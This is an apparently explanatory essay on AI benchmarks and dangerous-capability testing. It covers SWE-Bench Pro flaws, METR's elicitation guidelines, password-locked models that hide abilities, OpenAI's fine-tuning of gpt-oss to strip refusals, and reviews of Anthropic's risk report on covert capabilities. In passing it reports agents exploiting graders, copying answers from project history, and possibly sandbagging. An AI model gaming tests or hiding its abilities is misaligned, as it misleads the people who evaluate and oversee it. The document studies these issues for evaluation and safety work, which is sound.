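OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues built this benchmark at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, and described it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. To discourage training on the answers, the researchers used open-source code whose licenses restrict its use in closed commercial products, and bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks, held back 858 and kept the 276 from startups private. To avoid narrow tests, they had people write detailed requirements for each task and, where it mattered, list the function names the tests would use. OpenAI found less memorization than in Verified, and no model it checked could recite a complete fix.

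Top scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for only part of this. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in an early result and at 41.8% under a different setup, so about a third of the 57-point rise could have come without a new model. The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5, according to a table from R&D World (2026), while the highest score on the official leaderboard is 61.5%.

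The harness could even change which laboratory's model scored higher. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same simple harness and got 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's own harness, so the shared one probably failed to elicit its full ability, and the comparison doesn't settle which model is better.

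In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any broken tasks it missed.

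The reviewers again found tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out what the tests required. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro."

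Not all other developers followed. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on a model for scientific work, still included SWE-Bench Pro, but the model's developers had changed the test environment so that agents couldn't look up the answers in a project's history.

### What a pass on a broken task means

If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% is 587 passes. Even a model that solved every sound task would need another 75 passes to reach that total, and they could only come from broken tasks:

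587 − 512 = 75

This is a minimum. If the model solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 126 of the broken ones. The minimum is 56 if the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is right, and 105 if the engineers' count of 249 is. Scores have since risen further. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on its page *SWE-bench Pro*. That score would require passing at least 145 broken tasks.

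A model can pass a broken task without cheating. If the tests check too little, it may get full credit for an incomplete solution. But weak tests can't account for all 105 passes. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with some other main fault. The agents' smaller counts put that minimum at 26.

In those cases the model met a requirement that the instructions omitted or contradicted. It may have inferred the requirement from the style of nearby code, which is a real programming skill and would suggest that the reviewers were too quick to call the task broken. It may also have guessed, remembered the original fix from training, or found the fix in the project's history during the test. All of these raise the score equally, and telling them apart would require a record of what the model did on each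 task.

### From test to training environment

Researchers can also use a coding benchmark with an automatic grader to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. A SWE-bench task can be used this way because it includes a problem, a codebase the model can work in, and tests that score the result automatically. Researchers call this combination an environment. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to run this kind of training, uses the term "gym environment" for the part of a SWE-bench task that runs the code and tests.

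The benchmark was connected to training from the start. Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests, taken from 37 other projects to avoid contaminating the test, and used them to train a model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey from September 2025, cites R2E-Gym, a collection of more than 8,000 automatically scored software tasks for models.

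The most direct evidence from a major model is in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai trained the model on about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, joined with the relevant code files, which came to about 160 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). It later used reinforcement learning to train the model in more than 10,000 environments built around real software engineering work. Both stages closely match what SWE-bench tests.

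The match alone doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the training. GitHub already stored programmers' work as issues and pull requests, and a laboratory that wanted to teach a model to program would probably have used them anyway. SWE-bench more likely contributed the method of turning those records into tasks that a computer could score automatically.

Training on tasks in this format also teaches models to explore a codebase and plan a change, as well as to write code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But if the reward depends only on passing the tests, a model isn't rewarded for writing readable code or leaving unrelated files alone. Faulty tests do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they produce wrong scores. Training on a task whose test is too narrow rewards the model for guessing what the test's author had in mind.

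### Did OpenAI gain from dropping the tests?

OpenAI had something to gain from both withdrawals. The 80.9% on Verified was Claude Opus 4.5's score, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and Anthropic's models had led that benchmark for most of its history. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores on Pro of 80.3% for Anthropic's new model and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI declared that test broken a month later. OpenAI also selected the problems for the first audit based on where its own model failed.

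Independent checks of Verified only partly support OpenAI's findings. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed, well below the 16.4% that the audit implies. It has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had project maintainers review patches that the grader had rejected, and they found a valid one in only 1 of 27 issues. With so small a sample, the true rate could be almost one in five. METR's maintainers also judged individual rejected patches, whereas OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, where unfair tests should be more common.

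The case against Pro has better outside support. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, because some models had copied answers from a project's history. In May, the startup Datacurve had reported that Pro's grader accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time, according to *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First, Exposes Systematic Grading Errors in SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), an AI-written article in The Machine Herald. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in finding fault with Pro.

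Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's test in its index, and OpenAI benefited. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was still first with 77. When Claude Opus 5 came out, it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for first place, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

OpenAI's motive remains open to suspicion, but its conclusion about Pro doesn't depend on that motive. Pro was also a poor choice in February if OpenAI only wanted a test it would win. The timing is harder to defend, because a laboratory that audits a benchmark only when it is behind could bias the field's choice of tests even if all its findings are true.

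### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Both audits mainly checked whether the tests were fair to the models. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined the quality of the code that passed. Four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches. METR used this as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

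After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the issue, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR notes that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments, so they may be capable of better work. Still, the result shows that a score of 60% on Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

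Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge, and lesser criteria such as style. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

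Several of the grading methods address faults in the older benchmarks. To keep the tests from being too narrow, a language model adapts them to the names the agent chose before they run. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges readability. Before a task is accepted, its author tries to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that fails.

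In one task, the agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer therefore made this a blocker, and the patch scored zero. Like the narrow tests in Verified, this blocker fails working code because of how the agent wrote it. But here the instructions asked for the function to handle every warning, and a maintainer deliberately decided that this mattered.

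Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%. By October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) had harder tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. The new version gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, which is what most coding benchmarks test. This could be because the benchmarks' format shaped training, although users also write specifications and want models to follow them.

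In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. This supports OpenAI's view that ordinary pull requests make poor answer keys. Cognition also says FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition also sells a product that competes with some of the agents it ranks.

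Other replacements use longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that take agents an average of 27 million tokens per attempt, and leading agents solve fewer than 30% of them. With only 20 tasks, each one counts for 5% of the score. Its developers had reviewers attack the tests to find shortcuts, but agents still tried to exploit the grader or the environment in 13.8% of attempts. ProgramBench, from SWE-bench's creators, tests a different kind of work, which the SWE-bench website describes as building useful software from scratch. OpenAI has not named a successor to SWE-bench Pro, but wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models, as professionals in other fields did for its GDPval evaluation.

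### Audit trails for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes a rule for any benchmark, old or new: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, publishers would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which requirements the tests assume but the instructions omit, what checks were done for leaked answers, and what remains uncertain. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a second score on that part. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, has accepted the article.

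Laboratories already have some of this information. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorized, and that the model still led its predecessor when those problems were excluded. Anthropic published neither the list of problems nor the adjusted score, as ddxgz complains in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*. OpenAI added a note about memorization to GPT-5.5's score on Pro, and it did not publish which tasks its two audits had found to be broken. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to private tests such as Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks.

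A second score would be the most useful part, because readers could see at once how much of a lead depended on doubtful tasks. The rest of the trail would help only if someone followed it up. OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings when it released Verified in 2024, but the 82 flawed problems stayed in the benchmark. Finding them took at least six engineers per problem, which few outside groups could afford.

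## Tests for dangerous capabilities: when a low score can be trusted

The main harm from the unfair tests in SWE-bench is that developers lose some prestige. In a safety test, the same fault can lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it would otherwise have used. Readers of a coding leaderboard mostly worry that a high score is undeserved, whereas the worry with a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is that other people could get a much higher score from the same model.

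### From a feared harm to a test

OpenAI and Anthropic both start from a harm they want to prevent and work back to something they can measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each area it tracks, such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how an AI model would help them. It then sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) has since added another framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

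A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with a basic relevant technical background create known threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI says it will not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

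Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates known weapons from new ones. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. A model crosses it if it can replace the specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world, for work on a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

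No laboratory can check these thresholds by asking novices to make weapons, so OpenAI asks its models questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It runs automated evaluations on every model its policy covers, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal committee can then ask for slower studies, such as expert reviews or work in a biology laboratory. Anthropic's policy says that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and relies on written arguments in regular risk reports. This lets Anthropic consider new evidence, but it also makes it easier to explain away a high score.

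False alarms also do harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which denied the model's help to people with harmless questions as well as to anyone planning an attack. But a company can loosen a filter later, whereas it can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms in a safety test than in a product test.

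### How much a failed test should reassure anyone

Suppose a laboratory thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance that its model has some dangerous ability. It runs a test that reveals the ability 40% of the time when the ability is there, and the model fails. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would have the ability and the test would catch 120 of them. The other 180 would fail the test along with the 700 that really lack the ability, so 180 of the 880 failures, or about 20%, would be dangerous. If the test revealed the ability 95% of the time, it would miss only 15, and about 2% of the failures would be dangerous. In general,

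chance of the ability after a failed test = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

where p is the chance before the test and s is the share of cases in which the test reveals an ability that is there. The formula assumes that a model without the ability never passes.

A low score on the same test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If the starting estimate that a model has the capability is 80% instead of 30%, a model that fails the better test still has about a 17% chance of having it. A second test helps only if it is likely to catch what the first missed, and two tests with the same poor harness will tend to miss the same abilities.

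The number of attempts matters too, as it did for HumanEval. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who stops after ten attempts will see no success about 60% of the time and might conclude that the model can't do the task. Even 50 failures in a row would not rule out a 5% success rate, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts about 8% of the time.

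This calculation can overstate how much repeated attempts help, because some tasks may be impossible for the model. A model that solves half the tasks in a test once in every five attempts, and never solves the others, has an average score of 10%. With 50 attempts at each task, it would solve about 50% of them, whereas a model with a 10% chance on every task would solve more than 99%. An attacker also has to recognize a success and be able to keep trying after failures. A hacker can usually see within minutes whether a break-in has worked, though the target may notice the failed attempts. A novice in a biology laboratory may wait weeks to learn that a procedure has failed.

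The hardest number to find is s, because a laboratory can't count the abilities it has missed. It can only try to raise s through better elicitation and test its methods on models whose abilities it already knows.

### METR's procedure for narrowing the elicitation gap

In 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation, mainly for tests of autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. The steps also apply to other abilities. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, without doing all of that work themselves. A score for the model as it stands could be too low, because someone who stole it could fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), and many users may find better prompts than a small team of testers did.

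The tester needs one set of tasks for improving the model's setup and a separate set for the final score. The tester first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, then gives it the best available harness, with at least a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If there are several versions of the model or harness, the tester uses the best one. Public contests may limit the harness to keep the comparison fair, but such a limit would defeat the purpose of a safety test.

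Next, the tester reads the records of failed attempts and works out why each one failed. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or can't use something it read earlier. A tradeoff is a failure with a fix that helps on one task but may hurt performance on others. If a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, the tester could tell it to hurry, but the model might then make careless mistakes on other tasks.

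The direction of a model's errors helps to tell spurious failures from real ones. If the model always underestimates how hard tasks are, some training could probably remove the habit. If it underestimates some and overestimates others, it more likely has poor judgment. METR also suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake.

On the development set, the tester removes every spurious failure and tries to reduce the others by training the model or improving its harness. The tester continues until no major type of failure is left, or until they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. When the model then attempts the test set, the tester corrects only spurious failures and any other types they had already decided to forgive. For each such failure, the tester can fix the problem and run the task again,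 repair the attempt and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success.

Suppose a model passes 8 of 20 test tasks, and its 12 failures include 4 spurious ones and 3 tradeoffs. Its raw score is 40%, which rises to 60% if the spurious failures are counted as successes and to 75% if the tradeoffs are too. The higher figures estimate the score that more effort might reach. They may be too high, because a model that got past a bug could still have failed at a later step, so running the task again gives better evidence.

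METR asks testers to look for signs that something else has gone wrong. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may have two reasonable meanings, or the harness may sometimes crash. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the score drops after testers exclude or repeat some attempts, the testers may be gaming the result. Testers should also run the whole procedure on a model with known abilities to check that it produces a sensible score.

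METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines in about a month. It warns that the result may be too low if an easily fixed weakness doesn't show up as a distinct failure, and too high if testers label real failures as spurious. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it called them informed guesses. Labeling failures also takes judgment, and the people doing it may work for the company that wants to release the model. METR proposes that an outsider read the records and check the explanation of each failure.

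### When fine-tuning sets an upper limit

When testers run out of better prompts, they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research examines when the resulting score is an upper limit on what the model could do. It distinguishes the risk that people improve the model from the risk that the model itself does better in real use than in the test.

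When people do the testing, the main question is how their skill and effort compare with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill, and can put in more work, than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model combined. If the team can't get dangerous help out of it, those attackers probably can't either. The same team can't stand in for everyone who works on an openly published model, because those people will keep inventing new methods after the test ends. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve, and act if the result changes.

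It is harder to tell whether a model will do better in real use than it did in the test. A laboratory can divide its tasks into a training set and a test set, fine-tune the model to do as well as possible on the training set, and measure it on the test set. The result is an upper limit on how well the model will do in real use only if whatever holds it back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks, because fine-tuning can correct only the weaknesses that affect the training tasks.

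That condition can fail when tasks are scarce. If a laboratory has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, the model may have a weakness on just one of the other five, and training would not address it. If the laboratory makes the two sets more alike, the model may learn the ability during training, and its score would no longer show what it could do before. For example, a laboratory might want to know whether a model can recognize a secret signal and behave badly only when it appears. Redwood thinks even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to do this if trained on the task.

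Training must also reward the model's best work. Training on human examples may not do this, because models often succeed in ways that people don't. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate those participants might get worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding whatever works, but only if the graders can recognize a good answer, which will be harder as models become better than their graders.

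Even with good rewards, the training may not work. Expert examples are expensive, so developers may have too few. A model might build up a skill over a month of work on one problem, and developers may have no practical way to train on tasks that long. Small errors matter if a single success among many attempts would be a disaster. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would make all these conditions harder to check.

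Fine-tuning gives the most convincing upper limit on a model's ability when the laboratory has many tasks similar to the dangerous one, people who can recognize good work, and evidence that training on a few examples usually brings an ability out. The limit is less convincing when the model is better than the people testing it, which is also when a missed ability could be most dangerous. Redwood says that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, and recommends testing it on models that hide an ability the researchers already know about.

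### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with about 7 billion parameters on GPT-4's solutions, and the weak model it imitated had about 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they could measure how well the model did with the password, they knew how much of that ability each method had missed.

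The experiments used four main kinds of task: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticize, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When a task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on MMLU required a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries much less information. On code criticism, the score improved quickly but stayed well below the score the model reached when given the password.

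The unlocking also spread between subjects. Examples from one part of mathematics restored performance across the rest, and training on mathematics could help unlock programming in a model with both abilities locked. Unlocking often spread even when each subject had its own password, though the results varied across MMLU's subjects. A laboratory that fears a dangerous skill might learn something about it by training a model on related tasks. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

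The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

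The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognize one. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions and trained on the best 64 in each of 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. When the researchers had locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward.

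These results support fine-tuning as a test, but unlocking the skill was probably easier in this experiment than it would be in a real case. The researchers had taught the models the hidden skill shortly before locking it, which may have made it easier to recover. They checked this by training small locked models from scratch on a simple task, applying one function after another to a row of digits. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, although the total was still small. The experiment also covers only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, not what better tools or a large amount of new training could add.

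### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The problem is hardest when anyone can download a model's weights and retrain it, as with gpt-oss, which OpenAI prepared to release in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to retrain the model as an attacker might after its release. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning methods on the larger version of gpt-oss.

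First the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would have measured how often it refused and shown almost nothing about what it knew.

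The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. Asking several copies of the model and taking the most common answer didn't help. On external tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the retrained model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

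For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the tasks on simulated computer networks, which required a series of steps, without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

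Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the danger from models already available, and OpenAI released it. On biology, they argued partly that the retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and that OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. This argument depends on the earlier judgment being right. Their comparison with other open models is cautious in one way: they didn't retrain those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

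The biology result is more convincing than the cybersecurity result because the team found a large gap in biology and closed much of it. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools, and giving up early to guess an answer. Under METR's guidelines, a tester would class some of these as spurious and correct them before accepting a low score. The team tried several other methods, none of which added more than four points, but it used fairly simple harnesses and acknowledges that better ones might have drawn out more capability.

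### Exam questions and novices in a laboratory

All these tests examine the model alone, while the lower biology thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern what a person could do with its help. OpenAI tried to narrow this gap with TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests it used on gpt-oss. Experts with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They then introduced a mistake, described how the experiment turned out, and asked what had gone wrong. The final version has 52 protocols, and 12 other experts provided the human baseline.

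Even a good test of this kind gives the model a large part of the solution, because an expert has already noticed that something is wrong and chosen the details that matter. A novice may not notice the mistake, may describe it badly, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. But a model can answer many small questions over several weeks, so a test may miss some of the help it gives.

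A randomized trial with people can measure the combined effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is direct evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically give beginners practical skill.

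The trial can't show that the models gave no help. If a study splits 153 people evenly and half of the unaided group succeed, the aided group's success rate must be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. When success is rare, a trial of this size would usually miss a doubling from 5% to 10%. The result also applies only to the models people used, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It doesn't apply to the higher thresholds, which concern experts and well-funded teams.

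The two methods are useful for different decisions. If careful elicitation shows that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, a laboratory has good reason to think the model can't teach a novice, and the laboratory can easily repeat the test on every new model. A high score doesn't show whether anyone could use the knowledge, and a trial is the better way to find out. But a trial takes so long that the laboratory may have to decide on safeguards before the results arrive.

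### Anthropic's judgments on biology

Anthropic does not wait for proof that its models have crossed the lower threshold, CB-1. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having that level of ability but judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It described this judgment as much less clear than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also placed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, between the two thresholds, with some uncertainty.

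A model can therefore give significant help to a capable team and still be below CB-2, because that threshold requires it to replace a rare specialist, which is difficult to test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences. Studies with experts are probably closer to the feared harm than an automated test, but outsiders can't easily repeat them, and a laboratory can't run them on every new version.

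### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Its argument that the models are safe to use depends partly on a low estimate of their capabilities. The first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to cause harm without anyone noticing. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

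In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out harmful aims with confidence, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

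If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the reassurance will weaken with each stronger model, and an error in elicitation would matter more than an error elsewhere in the argument. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

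METR had much more access for its next review, which was about using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives an early warning only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it, and METR and Anthropic couldn't agree that these models were still below it, even though they shared a good deal of evidence.

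### The objection that no test can prove absence

No amount of elicitation proves that a model lacks an ability, because someone may still find a better prompt, tool or training method. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

A laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether particular kinds of people, with limited money, skill and time, could get dangerous help from it before the laboratory tests again. That doesn't require proof about every possible method. If testers try hard to get such help from the model and fail, that is good evidence that these people would fail too. The evidence is better still if the model fails at something the harm would require, such as moving through a simple computer network. A failure on one difficult exam is weaker evidence, because an attacker may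 not need a model that can pass it.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm. A remaining 2% chance of a fault might be acceptable in a coding product, but not a 2% chance that a model has an ability that could contribute to millions of deaths. If a laboratory can't lower that chance further, it can apply the safeguards for that ability anyway. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, after early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

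OpenAI tightened its security, monitored the model's actions more closely and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standards, but it did not stop development altogether. Its framework calls for a halt when a model has reached the Critical threshold and the company hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards. When a model only seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework calls for work on safeguards to begin. "Cannot rule out" is somewhere between those two cases, so the company had a lot of discretion over how to respond. The decision still shows that a laboratory can respond to a possible capability without first proving that the model has it.

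Laboratories can also make their claims about low scores easier to check. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance, and that they have left a large enough safety margin for later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and the evaluators later compare their forecast with what the model did. If outsiders quickly get much better results, the laboratory's elicitation was poor, and the laboratory should trust its other low scores less.

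## ARC-AGI: a test built to redirect research

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, is a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million, to draw researchers toward the kind of learning the puzzles require. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the prize's organizers define as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

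### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

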